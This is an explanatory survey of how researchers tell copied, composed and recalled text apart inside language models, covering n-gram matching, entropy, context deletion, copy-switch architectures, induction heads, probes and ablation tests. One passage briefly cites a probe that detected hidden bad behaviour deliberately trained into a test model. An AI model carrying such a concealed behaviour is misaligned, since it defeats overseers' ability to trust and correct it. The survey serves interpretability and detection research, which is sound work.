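# Telling copied text from newly composed text by a language model's internal signals

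## What is being told apart, and which parts of the model matter

Language models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some tokens repeat text the model has just read, while others form new sentences or reproduce facts and passages the model learned in training. A reader who sees only the answer often cannot tell these apart, and comparing the answer with its source settles only some cases. Researchers have therefore looked inside the model for signals that accompany copying and built detectors that use them.

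A model's context is all the text it can read when it writes a token, including its own output so far. Suppose the context contains the line "Invoice 7Q-4418: three pumps at 240 euros each, delivered to Turin". A user asks for a summary, and the model answers "Invoice 7Q-4418 comes to 720 euros, delivered in Italy."

### Copied, composed and recalled text

Copied text is output that reproduces a span of the context word for word because the model took it from there, such as the number 7Q-4418. Composed text reproduces no span of the context, though it may use facts found there. The figure 720 is composed, since the model had to multiply three by 240 to get it. The words "comes to" are composed because the invoice contains nothing like them. Paraphrased text is composed text that restates part of the context in other words, as "with a unit price of €240" would restate "at 240 euros each".

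"Italy" is recalled text. The invoice mentions Turin, which serves as a cue, but the country comes from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Recalled text also includes whole passages memorised in training. According to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), when models with around 1.5 billion parameters generate text without a prompt, about 1–5% of their tokens fall within exact sequences of 50 or more tokens from the training corpus. Many people would call that copying too, but the source is not in the context, as it is when the model copies the invoice number.

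| Part of the answer | Kind of text | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|
| 7Q-4418 | copied | the context |
| 720 | composed | the context, by way of a multiplication |
| Italy | recalled | the weights, on a cue from the context |
| comes to | composed | no fact involved, only wording |

A word can appear in both the context and the answer without having been copied. "Euros" appears in both the invoice and the answer, but the model might well have written it anyway, which would make the match an accidental repetition. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) describes the same problem with long passages. The researchers gave models a passage followed by a repetition of it, supplied the correct preceding words at every step, and scored the models' predictions of the repetition. Even without the first occurrence, a model can predict some of the tokens from the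 words that precede them in the passage. The researchers therefore measured copying as the gain in accuracy over predictions made without the first occurrence.

If we add the sentence "Turin is in Italy" to the context, "Italy" becomes a doubly supplied token, one that either the context or the weights could have provided. Deleting the added sentence would probably leave the answer unchanged, which makes the sentence look irrelevant even though it supports the answer. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this on a larger scale. They trained three open models further on a set of documents, so the researchers knew which passages the weights also covered. They then adapted four methods that score passages by their contribution to an answer, and used the scores to label each passage as new to the model or already covered by its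 weights. The best method got 52% of the labels right, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores separated the two groups no better than chance at any threshold, so a poor labelling rule does not explain the failure.

### Three separate questions

Research on this subject often runs together three questions:

- Was the wording copied?
- Did the information come from the context or from the weights?
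- Were the words the model's own, or did someone else supply them?

The figure 720 shows why the wording and the information need separate answers, since the information came from the invoice but the wording did not. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) uses "copy" for any answer that the model takes from its context. In one example, the question is which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on, and the context falsely puts it in the Americas. The paper counts the answer "Americas" as a copy and "Antarctica" as recall. This usage makes little difference when answers are this short, because taking the information means taking the word. It matters more in longer answers, where a detector trained on data labelled this way could disagree with one trained on word-for-word spans about every paraphrase.

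Whether text is copied is also a separate question from whether the model produced it. An operator can type the opening of the answer, "Invoice 7Q-4418 comes to", and let the model continue from there. The invoice number then matches the invoice, but the operator supplied it. Experimenters often supply words this way on purpose, which is called teacher forcing. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), which studies how long a model's internal state retains traces of its prompt, places the same human-written continuation after two different prompts. Because the continuation is identical, any difference between the two internal states along it must come from the prompts. However, the model did not produce those words, so a signal found on them needs a further test on text that the model writes freely.

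### Who wants to know

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, open with the case of Air Canada, which was held responsible for its chatbot's misinformation. In their retelling, a customer asks about a bereavement fare and the chatbot confidently offers 90 days to claim under a rule that never existed. Had the airline known whether the answer came from its policy documents or from the model's weights, it could have checked the answer against the policy. The answer's source matters here, not its wording, because a faithful paraphrase of the policy would have done no harm. But knowing the source does not establish that an answer is true, since Brink and colleagues found that models also give wrong answers when they draw on the right source.

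Publishers and people worried about privacy have more reason to care about exact wording, because memorised passages can amount to plagiarism or expose private data, as Chang and Bergen note. Developers of systems that retrieve documents for a model want to know which documents supported an answer. Trinh and colleagues warn that if a document scores low because its fact was also available from another source, the system may discard evidence that a reader would need to verify the answer.

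Engineers can also use the distinction to speed up text generation. In speculative decoding, a fast method drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once. While the model is copying, the best draft is simply the next stretch of the source passage, but at other times that draft wastes effort. Eisenstadt, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in a separate paper also called *To Copy or Not to Copy*, used a copying detector to choose the drafting method and produced up to 15% more tokens per second than a strong existing system. A wrong call only slows generation, because the large model still checks every token, whereas an auditor who wrongly accuses a model of copying has no such check to correct the mistake.

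### The parts of the model

Some earlier systems had a component that made the choice between copying and composing explicit. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, built a network for summarising news articles that computed, at every step, a number between 0 and 1 called p_gen. The probability of writing a word *w* was

P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × (total attention on the places where *w* stands in the source).

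P_vocab is the probability of composing the word from a fixed vocabulary, and the attention term is the probability of copying it. A string such as 7Q-4418, missing from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, could appear in the summary only by being copied. A common word such as "euros" could receive probability from both terms, so even in this network not every word was purely copied or purely composed.

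Today's language models are transformers, and a standard transformer has no such switch, so anyone who wants to know whether it is copying has to infer this from components that also do other work.

A transformer first splits text into tokens from a vocabulary, which usually has between 30,000 and 250,000 entries, according to Chang and Bergen's survey. An invoice number usually takes several tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, usually 10 to 100. The vector for one token position at one layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the current position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which the program uses to pick the next token.

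Within a layer, an attention module and a feed-forward network each add something to the hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of models, write the step (leaving out some rescaling) as

state after the layer = state before + attention output + feed-forward output.

The sum is useful to researchers because they can ask what each component contributed.

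Attention modules consist of attention heads working in parallel. Each head picks earlier positions to read from and moves information from them to the current position. It computes a "query" vector for the current position and a "key" vector for each position it can read. The match between the query and the keys sets the head's attention weights, which add up to one and show where the head looks. The head then mixes "value" vectors from those positions according to the weights, and writes to the current hidden state by adding a transformed version of the mixture.

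Suppose the model has written "Invoice 7Q-" and is about to write "4418". An attention head is helping to copy if it places most of its attention on "4418" in the invoice and writes a vector that raises the logit of "4418". The best-known heads of this kind are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the logit of the token that followed it.

Knowing where an attention head attends is not enough to tell what it outputs. See and colleagues give the example of a network that produces the new word "beat" in "Germany beat Argentina" while attending to "victorious" and "win" in the article. A detector that relied on attention weights alone could mistake this paraphrase for copying.

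Feed-forward layers work on each position separately, so they cannot bring in anything from the invoice themselves. They transform what is already in the hidden state, and Barez and colleagues describe them as often retrieving facts learned in training. The step from Turin to Italy is of this kind. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a close parallel in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, where Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found internal features (patterns of activity) that represented Texas, although the prompt does not mention it. When they suppressed these and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the result shows that such a step can happen but not how common it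 is.

Some models, such as DeepSeek-V3, use mixture-of-experts layers in place of single feed-forward networks. Each of these layers contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The router's choices, called expert routing, are another record of how the model processed a token.

When the context and the weights both supply a token, its source is also hard to trace in the model's internal signals, because every component adds to the same hidden state. If the context contains "Turin is in Italy", some attention heads may copy "Italy" from that sentence while feed-forward layers supply it from the weights, and both raise the same logit.

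### Finding a signal and measuring it

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property off hidden states. Researchers collect hidden states from tokens they have already labelled as copied or not copied, then fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

probability of copying = σ(w · h + b),

where *h* is the hidden state and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model itself stays unchanged.

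A common measure of such a detector is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on how rare the positive cases are, so a high value can be misleading when they are rare. If 100 of 10,000 tokens are copied, a detector that flags 95% of the copied tokens and 5% of the others can have an AUROC as high as 0.99. But it flags 95 copied tokens and 495 others, so about five of every six flags are wrong.

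The F1 score, here about 0.28, shows this. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases found (unrelated to recalled text). Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Brink and colleagues report up to 0.96 macro-F1 for probes that classify answers as drawn from the context or from the weights.

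Neither score can establish that the model uses the information a probe decodes. Hidden states may contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe can decode it as easily as anything else. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, identifies this as a main limitation. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers intervene on its internal states.

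Ablation means removing or replacing a component's output to see what changes. Activation patching replaces that output with the one the same component produced on a different input. For example, a researcher could run the model on the original invoice and on a version numbered 9K-2071, then insert one head's output from the second run into the first. If the logit of "2071" rises and that of "4418" falls, the head carries information that the model uses to write the number. Farahani and colleagues instead added a vector to the hidden states at the position of the false answer in the context. Gemma2-2B, a small Google model that had almost always repeated the falsehood, then gave the true answer in up to 66% of cases on one set of questions.

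Probes and interventions can disagree in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, probes could recover the count from certain positions in the final layer, although patching those positions no longer affected the answer. Patching positions in the middle layers did change the answer, even though probes recovered little there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that ablating features used by both the probe and the model flipped the model's output far more often than ablating the same number of features used only by the probe. An ablation that has no effect is weaker evidence because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same output by another path.

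Whether a probe needs to read a direction that the model uses depends on the probe's purpose. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that detected hidden bad behaviour, deliberately trained into a test model, with an AUROC above 0.99. They consider it valuable as an alarm even if the model doesn't use the direction the probe reads. The same reasoning applies to a detector that only flags likely copying for a person to check. But showing that a particular head copied the invoice number requires an intervention on that head.

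## Labelling tokens first: text matching, uncertainty and removing the context

Before researchers can look for internal signals of copying, they need tokens already labelled as copied or not copied. They usually take these labels from the text itself or from the probabilities that the model assigns to its next token. These methods also serve as the baseline, because reading hidden states is useful only if it correctly classifies tokens that the simpler methods get wrong.

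### Matching the text

The simplest method looks for stretches of output that also occur in the context. A run of *n* consecutive tokens is called an n-gram. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, list every n-gram in the prompt, slide a window of *n* tokens along the output, and count the windows that appear in the list:

overlap = matching windows ÷ (m − n + 1),

where *m* is the length of the output and m − n + 1 is the number of windows. To label single tokens instead of scoring a whole text, one can mark every token that lies in at least one matching window.

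Fang and colleagues applied the measure to the reasoning that seven models wrote out before answering arithmetic problems hidden in long prompts. With *n* = 3 and prompts of about 8,000 tokens, the overlap ranged from 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. At 64,000 tokens it reached 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus. Many three-token matches could be stock phrases, so the researchers also used *n* = 10, which they regard as unambiguous evidence of transcription. The overlap for Qwen3.5-9B was still 52.7% at the longest length. Ten-token coincidences are rare in ordinary prose but may be more common here, because a program wrote the problems and their sentences probably resemble one another more than ordinary sentences do.

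With a small *n*, text matching labels far too much text as copied. Godey and Artzi (2026) report in *Copy-Paste Language Models* that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web pages used for training, have already appeared earlier in the same 4,000-token context. With *n* = 1, most of this text would count as copied.

A large *n* misses short copies. Suppose the model splits "7Q-4418" into five tokens, so that "Invoice 7Q-4418" is a match of six. A window of ten misses this match, which a window of five would find, even though the invoice number is the clearest copy in the answer. Names, dates and amounts are often this short, and they are often what an auditor wants to trace. Eisenstadt and colleagues trained their copying detector on labels based on five-token matches.

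Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, avoid choosing *n*. Their procedure, written for news summaries, starts at the first word of the summary and finds the longest stretch from there that also occurs in the article. It marks that stretch as a fragment and continues after it. A word with no match counts as new. Two numbers then describe the summary:

- **Coverage** is the share of its words that lie in fragments.
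- **Density** is the sum of the squared fragment lengths, divided by the number of words.

In their example, a ten-word summary contains fragments of three and four words, so its coverage is (3 + 4) ÷ 10 = 0.7 and its density is (3² + 4²) ÷ 10 = 2.5.

The invoice answer has nine words. Ignoring punctuation, the procedure finds "Invoice 7Q-4418" and the single words "to", "euros" and "delivered". Coverage is 5/9, or 0.56, so the answer looks more than half copied. Density is only 7/9, or 0.78, because most of the fragments are single words. Grusky and colleagues introduced density because a summary can rearrange an article's words to say something the article does not. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) applies the same procedure to language models' answers and the passages the models were given.

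Exact matching also fails on near-copies. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes a check meant to find 13-grams outside the abstract that AI-written papers shared with the human papers whose titles and abstracts the models had seen. GPT-4o's papers scored slightly higher than the others, probably because they contained near-copies of the abstract, which has different line breaks and hyphenation in the source's PDF text.

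A single changed token can disrupt matching even more. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) lists a model's most likely continuations of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. This is recalled text, but the matching problem is the same. The most likely continuation, with a probability of 14.8%, differs from the book by one token, and the exact text comes second at 14.3%. Another continuation is only two edits away from the book but differs at 22 positions when compared token by token, because one inserted or missing token shifts everything after it. Edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions, avoids this problem.

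Looser matching produces more coincidental matches, so it needs longer spans. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) accepts near-exact matches only when they are long enough to make memorisation by far the most likely explanation. This procedure may miss real cases, which is reasonable when the goal is to show that a model memorised a book, but it would not help detect copied text as short as an invoice number.

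Text may also come from the context even when it doesn't match it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticises a study in which models expanded plot summaries into passages that sometimes matched the original book. The study discounted stretches of five or more words that the passage shared with the summary, and attributed the remaining matches with the book to memory. The critique points out that a capable model could have reassembled the book's wording from names and events in the summary without copying five words in a row.

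Text matching also recognises copying late during generation, because a window of five tokens cannot match until the model has written all five. Someone labelling a finished text can go back and mark the first four. An internal signal could improve on text matching for live detection if it appeared at the first copied token.

### Measuring the model's uncertainty

Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are:

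H = −Σ p(w) log p(w),

where the sum runs over all tokens *w*. It is zero when one token is certain. With natural logarithms, e^H gives the number of equally likely options that would produce the same uncertainty.

Xu, Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty*, tested whether entropy separates copying from composing. They studied two summarisers, PEGASUS and BART, on two news datasets: CNN/Daily Mail, whose summaries take much of their wording from the article, and XSum, whose summaries are single, mostly reworded sentences. They used text matching with *n* = 2, labelling a pair of consecutive words as copied if it occurred in the article.

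| Dataset | Median entropy, pair found in the article | Median entropy, new pair |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.95 (about 2.6 equal options) | 2.27 (about 9.7) |
| XSum | 1.20 (about 3.3) | 1.75 (about 5.8) |

Entropy also changed within a sentence. On CNN/Daily Mail, it was high at the start and fell below 2 after the first fifth of the tokens. From reading the summaries, Xu and colleagues concluded that the models made a few uncertain choices to select a source sentence, then copied it with little uncertainty. On XSum, entropy fell considerably only after four-fifths of the sentence.

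Low entropy is a poor label for copying because it shows that the model is certain of the next token but not why. Xu and colleagues found that entropy also tends to be low inside a grammatical phrase, as when "York" follows "New", which a model can predict without a source text. A model that multiplies reliably would be just as certain of "720" as of "4418". The label would also miss the start of a copied sentence, where the first copied tokens have high entropy.

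### Removing the context

A more direct test asks how much a token's probability depends on the context. The researcher deletes the source passage, keeps the request and the answer written so far, and runs the model again. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the difference as

Δ = log P(w | context, query) − log P(w | query).

A positive Δ means that the context made the token more likely. The following figures for the invoice answer are invented for illustration.

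| Token | Probability with the invoice | Probability without it | Δ | Copied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4418 (after "7Q-") | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 9.2 | yes |
| 720 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 6.8 | no |
| Italy | 0.60 | 0.03 | 3.0 | no |
| euros | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.9 | unclear |
| to (after "comes") | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 | no |

The invoice number, "720" and "Italy" all depend heavily on the context. Without the invoice, the model lacks the numbers it multiplies to get "720" and the city, Turin, from which it infers "Italy". The test therefore finds tokens that need the context, and only some of those are copied. A cut-off of 8 would pick out "4418" in this table but would not work in general, because Δ depends on how hard a token is to guess without the source, and a long computed total can be as hard to guess as an invoice number.

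A small positive Δ is even weaker evidence of copying. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* restates an earlier finding that tokens tend to become more likely just because they appear in the context. This general effect could account for some of the rise for "euros".

Researchers can also delete smaller pieces of the context to find out which ones mattered. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) removes one earlier word at a time and compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after. In two examples from Qwen-3.5-4B, most deletions changed the probabilities little, but a few changed them a great deal. Some of those few words were far from the current position, so testing only the nearest text would miss them.

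Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, sorted every token that a summariser wrote by testing the effect of removing the article. They compared the full model's prediction with two made without the article, one from BART before it was trained to summarise and one from the trained summariser. All three predictions used the summary so far. Xu and Durrett measured disagreement by summing the absolute differences in probability over the vocabulary, which gives 0 for identical predictions and 2 for predictions with no overlap. They counted a distance of up to 0.5 as agreement.

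| Mode | General model without the article | Summariser without the article | Share of tokens on XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | agrees | agrees | 17.6% |
| Context | disagrees | disagrees | 69.6% |
| Pre-training | agrees | disagrees strongly | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning | disagrees strongly | agrees | 2.1% |

The remaining tokens, about 8%, fell between these groups. The fine-tuning mode contained patterns learned from the training summaries, such as a stock phrase introducing a series of letters from African journalists.

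One of their examples shows that a word in the context mode need not be copied. The article reports a speech by "the prime minister", and the summary begins "David Cameron". After "David", the summariser gave "Cameron" a probability of 0.01 without the article and 0.90 when given only the word "minister" from it. The name depended on the context, but the model could supply it from its weights once it had that cue, just as "Turin" leads to "Italy".

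The same summary names the Labour candidate, Sadiq Khan. "Khan" appears in the article, but the general model gave it a probability of 0.99 even without the article, because "Sadiq" was already in the summary. The article did affect the prediction of "Sadiq", since hiding "Khan" in the article cut the probability of the first piece of "Sadiq" from 0.97 to 0.38. The earlier part of an answer can therefore contain information from the deleted source, which makes later tokens look independent of that source. The same would happen if the invoice summary mentioned 7Q-4418 a second time.

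Xu and Durrett also ran the summariser on single sentences of the article. For half of the context-mode tokens on XSum, the best single sentence gave the token a probability of at least 0.96. Other tokens needed two sentences together. Composed text can draw on several parts of the source in this way, and text matching would find none of them if the wording was new.

### When the weights hold the same text

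Removal gives the wrong answer on doubly supplied tokens, which the model could produce with or without the deleted text. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the sentence "Turin is in Italy" raises the probability of "Italy" from 0.60 to 0.65. Deleting the sentence then gives a Δ of only 0.08, whether the model ignored the sentence or copied "Italy" from it. The two cases give the same result because deletion creates a new run, in which the model may reach the same token by another path, and doesn't show how the model reached it in the original run. A second copy of the sentence elsewhere in the context would also keep Δ small, even if the model had copied from the first.

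This can happen to long passages as well as single facts. In one of Xu and Durrett's examples, a CNN/Daily Mail summary repeated an article's sentence about a footballer who replaced the injured Adam Lallana in the England squad. Text matching would label the sentence as copied. But without the article, the general model still gave the first piece of "Lallana" a probability of 0.96. Xu and Durrett suspected that BART's training data included some of these articles. They could not inspect that data, but they found 512 of the 11,490 test examples in OpenWebText, a public web collection of the kind used to train such models. General knowledge about the player could also explain the prediction.

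Context attribution methods are more elaborate forms of removal that score each passage by its contribution to an answer. Trinh and colleagues tested four of them:

- ContextCite deletes random combinations of passages and fits a simple linear model to the effects.
- AttriBoT approximates the effect of leaving out one passage at a time.
- TracLLM combines leave-one-out scores with a search that makes long contexts manageable.
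- TokenShapley averages a token's contribution over different combinations of the others, and it works from hidden states instead of the answer's probability.

The researchers built WMDP-Cyber++, a dataset of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, so that they would know the right answers in advance. Each question came with six passages, three from documents they had used to train the models further and three from documents they had held back. They shuffled the passages, and GPT-4o smoothed them into one continuous text. For the labelling test, they kept only questions that a model answered correctly without any context after the extra training but not before it, which showed that the training had taught it the answer.

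Under the labelling rule, a relevant passage that had little effect on the answer was probably one that the weights already covered. TokenShapley reached the 52% reported in the previous section, using Llama 3 8B. Its scores changed only slightly after the extra training, while those of the other three methods fell. Reading hidden states therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself if the score still depends on how replaceable a passage is.

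The extra training also changed which passages the methods ranked highest. Agreement between a model's rankings before and after training ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. A passage's score thus depends partly on what the model already knows, even though the passage supports the answer equally well before and after training.

Some of the errors in this test may come from passages that contribute nothing to the answer. Such passages should get a low score whatever their origin, but the test labels them by whether the model's weights already contain their information. Even so, the result rules out using a low score as evidence that the model relied on its weights. Probes trained to separate facts read in the context from remembered ones instead learn from answers whose source is known.

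### Models with an explicit copy switch

Researchers could avoid these inferences if the model recorded whether it was copying or composing. The pointer-generator network of See and colleagues comes close, since it computes a value, p_gen, that sets how much composing and copying each count towards the next word. It computes p_gen from a weighted sum of three vectors: a summary of what it is attending to, its current internal state, and the word it has just written. It learns the weights by predicting the next word, without labels for which words are copies.

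Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *To Point or Not to Point*, examined what p_gen tracked. It averaged 0.204 on CNN/Daily Mail, so the network relied heavily on copying. Part of speech alone explained 59% of the variation in p_gen, which was low for numbers, currency signs and names and high for punctuation. Sentence-final punctuation made up 92.1% of all tokens with a p_gen above 0.95. The network seemed to generate new tokens largely to cut copied sentences short and join them.

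A high p_gen did not guarantee new text. Among five-word sequences that ended with a sentence's final punctuation, 52% also occurred in the article, compared with 12% in summaries written by people. Often the network wrote the next token of the phrase it was already copying. In an invented example, p_gen is 0.8, the composing side gives "euros" a probability of 0.10, and the copying side gives it 0.90. Composing contributes 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08 to the total and copying contributes 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.18, so copying supplies about 70% of the probability despite the high p_gen. A label for a single word should therefore use copying's share of that word's total probability, not p_gen alone.

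Wilber and colleagues also forced p_gen upwards. The network still mostly copied sentences after moderate increases, but larger ones introduced synonyms and then mistakes, including a wrong age and a wrong number of goals for a footballer. On XSum, p_gen averaged 0.828 and part of speech explained only 23% of its variation. What p_gen meant depended on the summaries used in training, so a threshold set on one dataset would not carry over to the other.

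The models of Godey and Artzi bring the idea to current transformers. Copy-Paste Language Models keep the usual output layer and add a copying head beside it. This head compares the current hidden state with every earlier position and turns the matches into attention weights. It then adds up the weights of positions that hold the same token, which gives the copying probability, P_copy. The final probability is

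P(w) = (1 − λ) × P_LM(w) + λ × P_copy(w), with λ = c × (1 − s).

The usual output layer produces P_LM and also gives a probability *c* to a special marker for copying. The quantity *s* is the share of the copying head's attention that goes to an extra slot, the sink, which stands for "no suitable position". Copying therefore has a large influence only if *c* is high and *s* is low. As with p_gen, the model learns this from next-token prediction without any copying labels.

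To test copying in isolation, Godey and Artzi gave their models a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. Random tokens solve the labelling problem because the weights cannot contain the sequence and the patterns of ordinary language don't help predict the next token. At 1.7 billion parameters, the Copy-Paste models that could attend to the whole context predicted the repetition almost perfectly at every length tested. The equivalent ordinary model got worse as the distance grew, and on sequences of 2,048 tokens it did worse than a uniform guess.

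The Copy-Paste models did this with far fewer induction heads. Godey and Artzi counted an attention head as an induction head if, during the repetition, it placed on average more than 0.3 of its attention on the token that had followed the current one the first time. On sequences of 128 tokens, they found 4 such heads in the Copy-Paste models and 13–15 in the ordinary ones. The added head did much of the copying instead, so the number of induction heads does not measure how well, or how much, a model copies.

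The value of *c* also shows how much copying differs from repetition. About 60% of tokens in FineWeb-Edu have appeared earlier in their context, but the Copy-Paste models with access to the whole context gave the copying marker a low probability on most tokens of held-out FineWeb-Edu text. However, a low *c* does not prove that a token was composed or recalled, since the remaining induction heads can still copy it through the usual output layer.

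## Finding the heads that copy word for word

Induction heads do much of the word-for-word copying in an ordinary transformer, which has no added copying head like the one in Godey and Artzi's models. They are scattered among hundreds of heads that do other work. To use them as a signal, a researcher has to find them, check that the model relies on them, and measure what they add to each token.

### The induction circuit

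Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, gave the definition of an induction head that most later work uses. Such a head depends on another head in an earlier layer. Suppose a model splits 7Q-4418 into the five tokens "7", "Q", "-", "44" and "18". It has read the invoice and has just written "Invoice 7Q-". The two heads then produce "44" as follows:

1. While the model reads the invoice, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds what it finds to the hidden state. The hidden state at "44" now records that the preceding token was "-".
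2. At the newly written "-", the induction head forms a query for "-". Its keys contain the records of preceding tokens, so the best match is the position of "44" and not the earlier "-".
3. The induction head reads "44" from that position and writes a vector that raises the logit of "44".

The same steps then produce "18" after "44". They work for any pair of tokens, including an invoice number that never appeared in training.

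A single layer cannot form an induction head, because a head in the first layer compares only the two tokens, and nothing about "44" indicates that "-" came before it. Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in one-layer models. When they changed the architecture so that each key also contained part of the preceding position's key, one-layer models became much better at using earlier text. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, seems to have a second method, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it.

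In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested the explanation in two-layer models without feed-forward layers. Scherlis replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the performance lost by ablating the head came back. For the previous-token head, attending only to the preceding token recovered 99% of the lost performance. For the induction head, attending to the first token of the text and to exact one-token matches recovered about 65%. Adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%.

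Longer matches help when a token has occurred more than once. If the model split the invoice number into single digits, "4" would have two earlier continuations, "4" and "1". A head that matches one token cannot distinguish between them, but a head that matches two can, because "-4" is followed by "4" and "44" by "1".

### Scoring every head on random text

To find induction heads, researchers run the model on a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence, as Godey and Artzi did. They then give each head two scores, one for each part of the definition.

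The prefix-matching score measures where a head looks. For a sequence of *N* tokens repeated once, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) computes it as

score = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ a(i, i − N + 1), for i from N + 1 to 2N − 1,

where a(i, j) is the attention from position *i* to position *j*. With the sequence A B C D E A B C D E, *N* is 5, and the second A stands at position 6. The formula takes its attention to position 2, where B followed the first A. A perfect induction head scores 1. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small open models, compared with about 0.011 for a random head.

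The copying score measures how much a head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to, relative to other tokens. Olsson and colleagues ran each head on 25 random tokens and converted its output directly into changes in the logits. They subtracted the average change and kept only the increases. The score is the attended token's share of the total increase, rescaled to run from −1 (only other tokens gain) to 1 (only the attended token gains).

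To copy text, a head must both attend to the right token and raise that token's logit. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores. These heads attend to the right token but lower its logit, as copy-suppression heads do. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tried to identify the training examples that strengthen induction heads and got worse results when it measured only where the heads attended.

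Even a head that passes both tests may do more than copy. Olsson and colleagues describe three heads from a model with 13 billion parameters:

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score | Behaviour on meaningful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 | repeats names, phrases and sentences |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 | attends to the matching word in another language |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 | attends to earlier examples of the same category |

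All three heads copy random sequences, so they are induction heads by definition. But when the model processes a French sentence and its German translation, the translation head helps write words that are not in the source. Other researchers have since described concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word instead of its next token.

### Checking the candidates by ablation

The scores show what a head does on random text, while ablating the head tests whether the model depends on it. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, shows how easily such tests can go wrong.

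Huang tested GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, on lines of the form "w1 w2 w3 w4 . w1 w2 w3", where the right continuation is w4. An attention module first computes each head's output separately, then mixes all the outputs with one matrix. Huang was auditing code that set a head-sized slice to zero after this mixing, which removed part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. The correct method sets the slice to zero before the mixing. None of the five heads that the faulty code ranked as most important were in the correct code's top five.

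Huang measured the log-probability of the right word rather than accuracy, because GPT-2 small completed 99.5% of the lines correctly and an ablation could greatly lower that probability without changing the model's answers. Huang used half of the 200 examples to choose the five heads whose removal lowered the log-probability most, and the other half to test them. On the test half, ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.41 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.03 for heads drawn at random and 0.05 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of five heads had as large an effect as the chosen five.

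But this does not show that the five heads copy. Ablating them also made arithmetic answers less likely, and in a larger rerun 27% of the random draws favoured copying over arithmetic at least as strongly. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers. In another comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Tom Lieberum applied their definition to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models and found likely induction heads mostly from the middle layers onwards. Ablation finds components that a task needs, which can include early heads that prepare the text for every later computation. A researcher looking for copying heads should therefore select them by their two scores first, then use ablation to confirm them.

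The random heads used for comparison should not be induction heads. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* excluded the 300 highest-scoring heads from its random draws.

Ablating a head can also understate its contribution, because similar heads may compensate. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) grouped heads by how their weights connect. Ablating the group that contained most of the induction heads removed virtually all of the model's copying of random tokens, but the five heads already identified as induction heads accounted for only 60.8% of that copying. The other heads in the group had almost no effect when ablated one at a time. *Reading Without a Reader* also found that ablating the feed-forward block in the top induction head's layer can hurt copying as much as ablating the head itself.

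### What the original study established

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, besides copying text, account for most in-context learning, which they defined as the improvement in a model's predictions as the context grows. They measured it as the difference in loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct token, between the 50th and the 500th token. Their evidence came from 34 models, some with one to six layers and others with up to 13 billion parameters.

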